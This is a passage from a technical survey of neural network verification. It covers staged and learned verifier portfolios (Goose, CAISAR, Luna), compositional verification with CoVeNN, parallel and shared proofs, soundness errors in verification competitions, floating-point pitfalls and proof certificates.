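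In neural network verification, the usual schedule starts with a quick search for counterexamples, then computes cheap bounds and leaves exact search for last. Suppose that 100 problems include 30 with easily found counterexamples and 40 that cheap bounds can prove. The counterexample search takes 1 second per problem, the bounds take 2 and exact search takes 60. A staged run then takes

100 × 1 + 70 × 2 + 30 × 60 = 2,040 seconds,

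while exact search on every problem takes 6,000. If all 100 problems needed exact search, the first two stages would add only 3 seconds to each, so trying them first risks little.

NNV also runs in stages, following this pattern. Kaulen and colleagues report that its developers choose the starting point based on the size of the network and its input, so NNV can go straight from sampling to exact analysis on a small network.

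### Goose and selection by predicted performance

Rather than follow a fixed schedule, Goose, a tool from the University of Waterloo and the University of Toronto, predicts which methods suit each problem and revises its plan when they fail. It chooses from 14 procedures (Scott, Pan and colleagues, *Goose*, 2022). Some are complete, such as Reluplex, nnenum and translations for general solvers like Gurobi. Others only search for counterexamples or compute approximate bounds.

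Scott (2024), in *Meta-Solving via Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning*, describes a later version, which works as follows:

1. Split the property into cases, as DNNV does.
2. Describe each case with about 200 numbers, such as the size of the network, the spread of its weights and the share of unstable neurons.
3. Use a small neural network to predict how long each procedure would take and whether the case has a counterexample.
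4. Divide a first budget of 30 seconds among the cases and procedures, giving more time to the promising ones.
5. If the problem remains unsolved, record which procedures failed, predict again and repeat with a larger budget.

The division among procedures uses the softmin function, which gives procedure i the share

exp(−sᵢ) / (exp(−s₁) + exp(−s₂) + …),

where sᵢ is the logarithm of its predicted time. With natural logarithms, exp(−sᵢ) is 1 divided by the predicted time. For example, if a case has 30 seconds and the predictions for three procedures are 10, 20 and 20 seconds, they get 15, 7.5 and 7.5 seconds. The last two would run out of time if the predictions were exact. But predictions are often far off, so it makes sense to give several procedures a short try.

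Scott trained the predictor on 10,000 randomly generated problems and tested Goose on the 2021 and 2022 competition benchmarks. The scores below add up the seconds for all problems, with an unsolved problem counted as twice its limit, so lower is better:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years | 81,456 | 162,076 |
| Goose with growing time budgets only | 109,041 | 176,079 |
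| Goose with selection only | 67,260 | 147,065 |
| Full Goose | 50,765 | 122,883 |
| Virtual best of the competing tools | 52,044 | 69,764 |

Goose improved on the winner's score by 38% in 2021 and 24% in 2022 (Scott gives 25.6% for 2022, which doesn't match the scores). Most of the improvement came from selection. Growing budgets helped only when combined with selection, and with growing budgets alone, Goose did worse than α,β-CROWN.

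In 2021, Goose slightly beat the virtual best of the competing tools, which was possible because it also includes procedures that did not compete. In 2022, it closed only about 40% of the gap between α,β-CROWN and the virtual best.

These results warrant some caution. The 2022 paper reported a 47.3% improvement on the 2021 benchmarks, using a larger predictor and more features, so the gain depends considerably on the version. Spek noted in December 2023 that the tool had no public implementation, and an undated Goose Project page still lists it as "upcoming".

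### Stopping runs that will fail

Prediction can also save time with a single verifier, by stopping runs that are likely to time out. König describes joint work with Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos on a model that does this for branch-and-bound verifiers. The model bases its predictions on features of the problem and information from inside the running verifier.

In the example with A and B, A spends 100 seconds on problem 3 before failing. Stopping that run after 20 seconds would cut A's total from 195 seconds to 115. But a wrong prediction could stop A after 20 seconds on problem 2, which it would have solved in 90. König reports that the method substantially reduces the amount of computation needed. It doesn't directly solve any new problems, but the user can spend the saved time running another tool or giving other problems a longer time limit.

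### Passing results from one tool to another

Tools in a portfolio repeat each other's work because each one starts from scratch. Beyer and Wehrheim describe a remedy from software verification called conditional model checking. A verifier that runs out of time records which parts of the program it has verified, and a second program can remove those parts so that an ordinary verifier only has to check the rest. A neural network verifier could similarly pass to another verifier the part of the input region it has not yet proved.

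Verifiers can also exchange bounds. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes bounds on the hidden neurons with α-CROWN and passes them to a mixed-integer solver. Tighter bounds can show that more ReLUs are stable, so the solver needs fewer 0-or-1 variables.

Suppose the absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, feeds a third neuron that computes ReLU(y − 1.5). Interval bounds give y ≤ 2, so the third neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5 and the solver needs a switch for it. Linear bounds give y ≤ 1, so the input lies between −1.5 and −0.5. The neuron then always outputs zero, and the solver can drop that switch. This leaves two unstable neurons and reduces the number of on/off patterns from eight to four.

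Tighter bounds help even when a neuron stays unstable, because they lower the upper line of its relaxation. For an input of 0, bounds of −3 and 3 allow outputs up to 1.5, while bounds of −1 and 1 allow outputs only up to 0.5. The true output is 0, so the tighter bounds leave less error for the solver to remove by splitting.

### CAISAR

Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) present CAISAR, a platform that aims to make this kind of cooperation routine. They work at CEA List, the French research institute that also develops PyRAT. A user writes the property once in the WhyML specification language, and CAISAR translates it for each verifier. For Marabou, for example, it turns the property into a search for a counterexample.

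The team wants CAISAR to choose suitable tools automatically, learn from past problems, and let tools exchange information. A reachability tool might run repeatedly with tighter bounds until its answer is precise enough, or its results might guide a test generator.

The version in the 2022 paper does much less. It can run several verifiers on the same task and report which succeeded and which failed. This goes further than DNNV, which offers a common interface but doesn't combine the tools' answers. CAISAR can also state a property of a whole pipeline, such as a neural network whose outputs feed a support vector machine (an older type of classifier). The paper leaves more advanced combinations, such as automatically splitting a goal into smaller ones, to future work.

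### Luna, a bound propagator for use inside other verifiers

Developers can also build a shared component into their own tools instead of connecting finished programs. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use auto_LiRPA, a Python library that computes α-CROWN bounds. Calling Python from a verifier written in C++ or MATLAB takes extra programming and adds startup time.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a C++ alternative. Luna reads ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and developers can run it from the command line or call it directly from C++ or Python. It only computes bounds, so a verifier that uses it still needs its own method for splitting a problem when the bounds are too loose.

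Luna first runs a quick interval pass to find the neurons that are already stable. It then computes CROWN bounds, which take more computation, only where unstable neurons remain, and tightens the result with α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu found that, on the 2025 competition benchmarks Luna supports, its bounds were as tight as auto_LiRPA's or tighter, and its running and startup times were lower overall.

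Luna handles fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, ReLUs and residual connections. For sigmoids it computes CROWN bounds but can't optimise the slopes. Its list of supported operations doesn't include max pooling or softmax, so it can't replace auto_LiRPA on transformers. Wider use of Luna would give more verifiers access to strong bounds, but it could also make them fail on the same problems, so running them side by side would help less.

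### What an outer portfolio adds to the best tools

Leading verifiers already combine several methods internally, so a portfolio of them may repeat much of the same work. Scott describes α,β-CROWN as a sequential portfolio because it runs incomplete and complete techniques one after another.

Spek's results largely support this objection. Adding other tools to α,β-CROWN reduced the number of unsolved problems by 7% on the digits and 11% on the photographs, but not at all on the lattice networks. Goose's gains were larger, but its score combines speed with the number of problems solved, so the gains don't show how many additional problems it solved. Both studies used versions of α,β-CROWN from 2023 or earlier. In the 2025 competition, there was likewise little for other tools to add.

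Default settings may have made a second tool look more useful than it would be to an expert, as in König's study of 79 networks. Spek points out that α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval-BaB used different settings for each benchmark in the competition, and α,β-CROWN sometimes used several for one benchmark.

An outer portfolio makes most sense for someone who has a new network, doesn't know how to tune a verifier and has spare hardware. It takes almost no programming, and one tool can still give an answer when another crashes. With thousands of similar problems, machine time matters more, so a staged run or a selector is probably better than running every tool on every problem.

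## Can a large network be verified in parts?

A large network can be cut between two layers and verified one part at a time, so that the verifier never has to hold the whole network in memory. This makes each problem smaller, which running several verifiers side by side does not. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that uses this approach. CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties, while the better of two leading verifiers proved 14 on its own. However, a cut discards information about how the values in the middle of the network depend on each other, which can make a true property impossible to prove.

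### The composition rule

Let N₁ be the layers before the cut and N₂ the layers after it, so that N(x) = N₂(N₁(x)). The user picks a set S of values at the cut and proves two statements:

1. N₁ maps every allowed input into S.
2. N₂ meets the output condition at every point of S.

Together, the two statements prove the property. If x is an allowed input, N₁(x) lies in S by the first statement, so N₂(N₁(x)) meets the output condition by the second. With more cuts, the output set of each part becomes the input set of the next. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof about N₁ guarantees that its output lies in S and the proof about N₂ assumes it.

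The hard part is finding S. Take the absolute-value network as N₁, so that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and let N₂ compute w = ReLU(y − 1). The property is w ≤ 0.5. It holds, because y never exceeds 1 and w is therefore always 0. But the proof works only for some choices of S:

| Set S | Does N₁ stay inside S? | Is w ≤ 0.5 on all of S? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ y ≤ 2 | yes | no, w reaches 1 |
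| 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.8 | no, x = 1 gives y = 1 | yes |
| 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.4 | yes | yes, w is at most 0.4 |

Interval bounds give the first set, which is too loose. The counterexample at y = 2 is spurious because no allowed input produces it. CoVeNN therefore returns only "proved" or "unknown" and never reports a property as false.

### How CoVeNN finds and repairs the sets

CoVeNN describes S as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each value at the cut. It first chooses where to cut, favoring cuts that few values cross and cuts at the start of a layer, which produce parts that existing verifiers can read. It also favors later cuts and the largest parts that the verifier can handle. In a residual network, a cut must also go through the skip connections, or some information would bypass S.

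The tool then works as follows:

1. Compute a coarse box at each cut with an ordinary verifier, and check whether the last part meets the output condition. If it does, stop.
2. Search for inputs that make each value at the cut as small or as large as possible. This gives a smaller, "sampled" box that may leave out some reachable values.
3. Pick limits between the sampled box and the coarse one, and ask the verifier to prove them.
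4. Where a proof fails, loosen the limit just enough to make it valid.
5. Check the last part again, and repeat for up to four rounds.

For an upper limit U, the guess in step 3 is

U = U_sampled + F · (U_coarse − U_sampled),

where F is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the search in the example had found only y = 0.8, while the coarse limit is 2. With F = 1/2, the guess is 1.4, which is the set that worked.

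The repair in step 4 can improve the box even when a guess fails, because these verifiers return a bound as well as a verdict. If the guess were y ≤ 0.8, the verifier could not prove it, but linear bounds would still show that 0.8 − y is at least −0.2. Rearranging gives y ≤ 1, a valid limit that is much tighter than the original 2.

Tightening every limit would take too long, so in each round CoVeNN tries to tighten only the limits on the P values with the widest ranges. Duong and colleagues found that the tool proved the most properties, 95, with P = 128. It proved 83 with P = 64, because it tightened too little, and 91 or 92 with P = 256, because the extra attempts at tightening often used up the time limit.

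### CoVeNN against α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT

The team tested seven networks with 20 robustness properties each. Four were residual classifiers for small photographs, with 6 to 36 residual blocks. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The VAE properties required the reconstruction to stay close to the original image when the input changes slightly. Each problem had a limit of one hour on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

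CoVeNN can use different verifiers for the parts, and the team tried it with NeuralSAT and with α,β-CROWN. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each setup proved:

| Network | Neurons | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 43,000 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE, wide | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 44,000 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
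| Residual, 6 blocks | 283,000 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 700,000 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 140) | | 95 | 59 | 14 | 11 |

CoVeNN did not split the 6-block network, so it proved exactly what its underlying verifier could prove alone. All of the gain came from the other six networks. Two or three parts were enough even for the largest, which has 110 layers.

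Refining the boxes helped mainly on the autoencoders. With NeuralSAT and only the coarse boxes, CoVeNN proved 45 properties. Refining the boxes added 50 more, of which 41 were on autoencoders and 9 on the 18-block network. It added none on the networks with 12 and 36 blocks.

α,β-CROWN's poor results on two of the autoencoders probably reflect missing features. Several of its optimisations did not support transposed convolutions, the layers that enlarge the image again, and the team did not tune it the way its developers do for competitions.

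### The memory test

A separate experiment shows where the two verifiers run out of memory. The team built residual networks of increasing depth and gave each tool ten random robustness properties per network, again with 24 gigabytes:

| Residual blocks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 proved, 4 unknown | 6 proved, 4 unknown | 6 proved, 4 unknown |
| 6 | 5 proved, 5 unknown | 5 proved, 5 unknown | 5 proved, 5 unknown |
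| 9 | 8 proved, 2 unknown | 9 proved, 1 unknown | 9 proved, 1 unknown |
| 12 | out of memory on all 10 | out of memory on all 10 | 7 proved, 3 unknown |
| 18 | out of memory on all 10 | out of memory on all 10 | 8 proved, 2 unknown |
| 36 | out of memory on all 10 | out of memory on all 10 | 6 proved, 4 unknown |

Splitting the network gained nothing up to nine blocks. With more blocks, the verifiers crashed unless the network was split. CoVeNN's advantage therefore comes mostly from needing less memory, and a GPU with more memory would probably narrow it. The team chose benchmarks that exceeded what current tools could handle, so the sevenfold gain doesn't apply to problems that already fit on the GPU. Running the verifiers on CPUs with 128 gigabytes of memory didn't help, because the operating system stopped them or a single pass of computing bounds took more than 30 minutes.

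### The cost of a wide cut

A box ignores any connection between the values at the cut. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂.

Since z = 2x₁, it lies between −2 and 2. But if we cut the network after y₁ and y₂, the box allows both to be 2 at once, so it allows z to reach 4. Refining the box can't prove a property such as z ≤ 3, because y₁ and y₂ each range from −2 to 2, and no smaller box contains all their values. The sloping set |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2 would work, since it implies z ≤ 2.

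That set has half the area of the box. In a layer with 50 independent pairs of this kind, the reachable values would fill only 1/2⁵⁰ of the box, or about a quadrillionth, but the second proof would have to cover the whole box.

More precise shapes are harder to compare. To check that one box lies inside another, a program compares two limits per value, which takes 2,000 comparisons for a layer of 1,000 values. For zonotopes, a common shape with sloping sides, the exact check can take exponential time. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues therefore enclose their zonotopes in boxes before comparing them (*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

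Refinement also helps less when the cut is wide. On the base autoencoder, which narrows to a bottleneck in the middle, CoVeNN narrowed the ranges of 90.6% of the neurons at the cut, by 31.2% on average. On the 36-block network, it narrowed only 1.1% of the ranges, by an average of 5.8%. The coarse boxes were tight enough for 13 of that network's properties, but refinement could do little for the other seven.

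Small networks with few inputs seem poorly suited to being verified in parts. Verifiers do well on ACAS Xu by splitting the ranges of its five inputs, but if the network were cut in two, the second part would have dozens of inputs.

### Sharing the memory without cutting

Vorobyov and Ilyushin split one proof across two graphics cards to save memory without losing precision. They did not give each card its own group of layers, since CROWN traces every bound back through all the layers to the input and the cards would have had to keep exchanging entire weight matrices.

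Their preferred method stores half of each weight matrix on each card and assembles the full matrix only when a layer needs it. The bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single card, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. A second method also splits the calculation and halves the memory, but it uses interval bounds inside some groups of layers. These lose precision for the same reason that boxes do at a cut, and on a six-layer network the output bounds were off by about 750.

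Neither method would likely help with the networks in CoVeNN's memory test. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each neuron in each open case take up most of the memory. For one digit network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes. The 36-block network has a million neurons but only 706,000 weights, under 3 megabytes in total, so sharing the weights would save almost nothing.

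### Dividing the cases among machines

A verifier can also keep the network whole, split the problem into cases as branch and bound does, and send the cases to different machines. In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues did this with Marabou, dividing either the input region or the on/off states of neurons. Some cases are far harder than others, so their algorithm gives each one a short time limit at first. If a case times out, the algorithm splits it further and gives the new cases more time.

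This method loses no precision, because the cases together cover exactly the original problem. But every machine must still load the full network, so dividing the cases doesn't help when computing bounds for even one case takes more memory than a machine has. The number of machines also limits the speedup, unless a lucky split finds a counterexample early. Meanwhile, the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. Verifiers that run on graphics cards already process many cases in parallel on one machine. The library behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands in a single batch.

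The program that divides the region doesn't depend on how the verifier works. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) models such a program, from the tool VERAPAK, in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. In the model, the verifier is a black box that may return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" for any piece. One could therefore replace the verifier without redoing the proof about dividing the region, as long as the new verifier is sound.

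### Reusing the proof for later layers

The composition rule can also save time when proving many properties of one network. Once a verifier has shown that N₂ gives the right class everywhere in S, it doesn't need to analyze N₂ again for any other input region that N₁ maps into S. Fischer and colleagues call a set like S a template.

Fischer and colleagues tested this on image patches. Suppose an attacker may change any one 2-by-2 square of a 28-by-28 image in any way. The square can be in 27 × 27 = 729 positions, and each normally needs its own proof. The researchers first look for the largest change to all pixels at once that they can prove harmless. They enclose the resulting values at an early layer in a box, and shrink the box until they can prove that the later layers handle everything in it correctly. Then they push the region for each position through the early layers only and check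 whether it fits inside the box. If it doesn't, the verifier continues through the later layers, so the method can still prove every property the verifier could prove without it.

On a seven-layer digit network, 94.1% of the patches landed in a template, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates instead of one raised the share to 95.0%, but building and checking them took so long that the total rose to 3.49 seconds, worse than with no sharing. Placing the template after the first layer would skip the most work, but too few regions matched, and the speedup was only 1.08×. The speedup was 1.83× after the second layer and 1.49× after the fourth.

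With one template at each of the second and third layers, speedups on four networks for digits and photographs ranged from 1.2 to 2 times. For small rotations combined with changes in brightness and contrast, they ranged from 1.6 to 2.9 times. These tests used fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, a local change stays local for several layers, so regions would match a template only later, when less work is left to skip.

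*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses a different part of earlier proofs. When a verifier finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, the method saves this fact for related queries about the same network. A combination that is impossible over a large region is also impossible over any smaller region inside it.

### Have different parts gone to different tools?

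The composition rule allows a different verifier for each proof, so one tool could prove that N₁ stays inside S and another could verify N₂. In the ml4acopf benchmark, for example, a ReLU tool could bound the outputs of the network that predicts how to run the electricity grid, and a tool that supports sines and squares could verify the layers that check the physics. But those layers check how the predictions relate to one another, and a box discards that information.

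In the main experiments so far, all parts went to the same tool. CoVeNN used either NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN throughout a run. Fischer and colleagues' algorithm allows for two verifiers, but they used DeepZ for both. One practical obstacle to mixing tools is that CoVeNN needs numerical bounds to repair its boxes, while many tools return only a verdict. Such a tool could still check a proposed S, but it couldn't help fix one that fails.

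In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to dividing the work between tools. Ising machines are special hardware for problems with many yes-or-no choices, but they can handle only a limited number of choices. To save space, Li and colleagues propose using ordinary bound propagation for the early layers and the Ising solver for the later ones. Their digit network has hidden layers of just 64 and 32 neurons, so it provides little evidence about large networks.

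Splitting a classifier by class is less promising for proofs than splitting it by layer. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) builds a smaller component for each class or group of classes and tests whether the components together choose the same class as the original. Language models mostly passed, but the components of image models often disagreed with the original near the boundary between two classes. Because the tests used sampled inputs, even a full proof about every component would not be a proof about the original.

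Using a different tool for each part is more common when the parts are a network and the machine it controls. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts that state what each component of an autonomous system, including its neural networks, assumes and guarantees. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language that translates one specification for two kinds of tool. Marabou verifies the network, and people write proofs about the rest of the system in a theorem prover such as Agda, which checks them. Splitting the system here also means that S can be simple, because a controller usually passes on only a few numbers, such as a steering angle.

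## Can the verdict of a chain of tools be trusted?

A user might fold a network's normalisation layers with DNNV, shrink the result with REDNet and then run several verifiers on it. If one of them reports that a property holds, the original network is certain to have that property only if every step was sound. A counterexample requires much less trust, because the user can check it by running the original network on it.

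### What each step has to preserve

A chain of tools turns the original problem P₀ into P₁, then P₁ into P₂, and so on. A proof of the last problem applies to P₀ if every problem with a counterexample leads to a next problem that also has one. Then if P₂ has no counterexample, neither does P₁, and neither does P₀.

A step can safely add violations, as an abstraction does, because running the original network on a reported violation shows whether it is real. A lost violation is harder to notice. Suppose a network computes ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 0.5. The property is false because x = −1 gives 1. If a translator mistakenly writes the input range as 0 to 1, the output is always 0 and every sound verifier can prove the property. Running more verifiers on the translated file won't reveal the mistake.

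### One unsound tool in a portfolio

If a portfolio accepts the first answer, one unsound tool can make the verdict wrong, especially if that tool is fast. In the ACAS Xu results that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025, SobolBox, which only samples inputs, usually reported a proof within about 3 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took about 8. A portfolio of these two would mostly return SobolBox's verdict. On one problem in the same benchmark, SobolBox gave a wrong answer, while five other tools found a counterexample.

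A safer portfolio accepts a counterexample from any tool once running the network confirms it, but accepts a claim of proof only from tools that are meant to be sound. Under this rule, SobolBox could still save time on false properties. Requiring two tools to agree on each proof gives more protection, but it takes longer and helps little if both tools use the same faulty code.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

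The organisers of the 2025 competition counted wrong answers in two ways. In the official count, a counterexample had to violate the property with no tolerance when they ran the network on it. The second count allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows both counts for the regular track, along with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues. All three sets of figures include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

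| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The count without tolerance is too low. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 1,080 problems, SobolBox got credit for 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples. These add up to 1,442, so the organisers must have credited both a proof and a counterexample on at least 362 problems. With the tolerance, 403 of SobolBox's answers on this benchmark counted as wrong.

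A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1 and the largest possible output is 0.9999995. The property is true, but a check with a tolerance of 0.000001 counts that output as a violation. PyRAT's two errors may have arisen this way.

The 2026 rules were meant to avoid both problems. A counterexample's input had to lie exactly inside the permitted region, and the organisers computed its output with a fixed version of the software that runs ONNX files. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof.

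These stricter checks probably explain most of NeuralSAT's 94 errors. The competition reports list the same version of the tool for both years, and 86 of the errors were on safeNLP, where NeuralSAT had none in 2025. SobolBox improved partly because it claimed far fewer proofs.

Among the newcomers, Vibecheck had no wrong answers, SuperSimple had 14, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. On safeNLP, 661 of Agate's answers counted as wrong, but 662 of the properties there were false, so most of these verdicts were probably right despite the faulty counterexamples.

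### How a counterexample can depend on the machine

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The property that this sum never exceeds 0.6 fails on a machine that adds from left to right but holds on one that adds from right to left. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. Kaulen and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples that hold on every platform. A verifier could do this by searching for inputs that break the property by a clear margin.

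### Tests with known answers

When one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the competition has no way to check the claim. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark. That benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples, so nobody could contradict the results. They later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

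Two benchmarks make it possible to check verdicts by using problems whose answers are known in advance. One of them, SAT ReLU, uses networks built from logic formulas and has 50 true and 50 false properties. In 2025, SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers and 10 correct ones on it.

The second benchmark hides counterexamples in the networks. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, proceed as follows:

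1. Pick a random input and a second point near the edge of the region around it.
2. Train the network to misclassify the second point, but only by a small margin.
3. At the same time, train it to classify correctly every other nearby input that an attack tries.
4. Run much stronger attacks, and keep the problem only if they all miss the planted point.

This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks the team examined, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from correctly classified inputs, although the regions extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

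The test exposed errors in three of the four verifiers. On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine false properties as proven when they split on neurons. Average pooling slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. The bounds were therefore wrong when windows overlapped. The library's developers have fixed the bug, but agreement between two leading verifiers can still be weak evidence when they share code.

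The 2023 version of Marabou reported 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers as proved. Its developers suspect a fault in its connection to the Gurobi solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

In the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark, all 50 properties were false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT wrongly claimed to have proved 12 of the properties, and CORA 18. NeuralSAT and CORA officially received points for these claims, which earned CORA all its points on the benchmark. The organisers say they will explore using known answers to judge such cases. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark, so the tool's perfect score is less informative than the other tools' errors.

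In 2026 the benchmark also included true properties. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems and Vibecheck solved 53, but Vibecheck scored higher because α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer.

These tests can reveal a bug but can't rule one out. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs from PyRAT, and none from any tool on the simpler ReLU networks. Those results are little evidence of how the tools handle layers the benchmark doesn't contain.

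### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

A verifier without bugs can still prove something false about a network, because the network rounds the results of its arithmetic when it runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

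*No Soundness in the Real World* goes further and shows that a deployed network can behave completely differently from the one the verifier analysed. Take the sum

s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴.

In exact arithmetic and in double precision, s is 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format that neural networks often use, s is 0, because this format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. An attacker could add 100 × (1 − s) to the score of a wrong class. This term would be zero in a verifier that uses real-number arithmetic, but it would add 100 points on a single-precision device.

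The paper's networks detect features of the environment they run in, such as the order of additions, and every verifier tested missed the hidden behaviour. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still analyse a different network from the one deployed.

This attack works only if the attacker controls the weights. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it matters mainly where a property holds by a tiny margin. One remedy is to require a margin larger than the possible rounding error. By a standard estimate, adding 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1 in single precision, in any order, gives an error of at most about 0.06. But this bound would grow from layer to layer, and a verifier that allowed for it might fail to prove many true properties.

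PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding, though their 2026 description limits this to runs on a CPU. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that no known method is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably. It suggests fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, which allows a guaranteed limit on the rounding error.

### How an exact rewriting changes the rounding

Rewriting a network for a verifier can also change how it rounds. For example, a maximum operation on x = 0.1 and y = −1000 returns 0.1. The ReLU version, ReLU(x − y) + y, first computes 1000.1. Single precision stores this as about 1000.09998, because a number this large leaves fewer digits for the fraction. Adding −1000 then gives about 0.09998. The error of 0.00002 is more than twenty times the tolerance the organisers used in 2025.

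REDNet's merging has a similar effect, because it adds a constant in one layer and subtracts it in the next. Folding a normalisation can change the network slightly even when evaluated in exact arithmetic, because the file can only store a number close to a new weight such as 1/3.

A proof with almost no margin is therefore doubtful. If the rewritten network is just as fast, deploying it instead of the original removes this difference, though the proof still ignores rounding.

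### What a proof certificate records

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature neural network verifier as "close to infeasible", because such tools are large and complex. When a verifier claims a proof, it can instead write a certificate, a record of its argument that a simpler program can check. The user then needs to trust only that program.

Marabou's certificates are trees, according to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). Each branching point records how the verifier split the problem, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine the leaf's equations into one that can't be true.

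The absolute-value network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, needs only two leaves to prove y ≤ 1.5. Let a and b be the two ReLU outputs, and suppose that y is at least 1.5. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the equations are

a − x = 0 and y − a − b = 0.

The certificate for this leaf is the pair of multipliers −1 and −1. Multiplying each equation by −1 and adding them gives

x + b − y = 0.

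But x is at most 1, b is 0 and y is at least 1.5, so the left side is at most −0.5. In the other leaf, x is at most 0, a is 0 and the first equation becomes b + x = 0. The same multipliers give a − x − y = 0, and the left side is again at most −0.5. The checker does this arithmetic and confirms that the two cases cover every x. It doesn't need any information about how the verifier found the split or the multipliers.

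### What checking costs

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that checking mostly involves walking through the tree and adding up multiples of equations. Checking needs no division, which helps limit numerical errors. If a leaf fails the check, the user gets a warning, but the property may still be true because sometimes only the certificate is flawed.

Certificates can be very large. A counterexample is a single input, but a certificate may need a leaf for every case the verifier closed. A million leaves with 1,000 multipliers each would take 8 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces certificate size by removing intermediate results that the final argument doesn't use. This also shortens checking but slows the verifier somewhat.

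The checker itself can also be wrong. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have since built a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls the first such checker for neural network verification. In a related field, Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports errors in three proof checkers for general logic solvers, including the widely known drat-trim.

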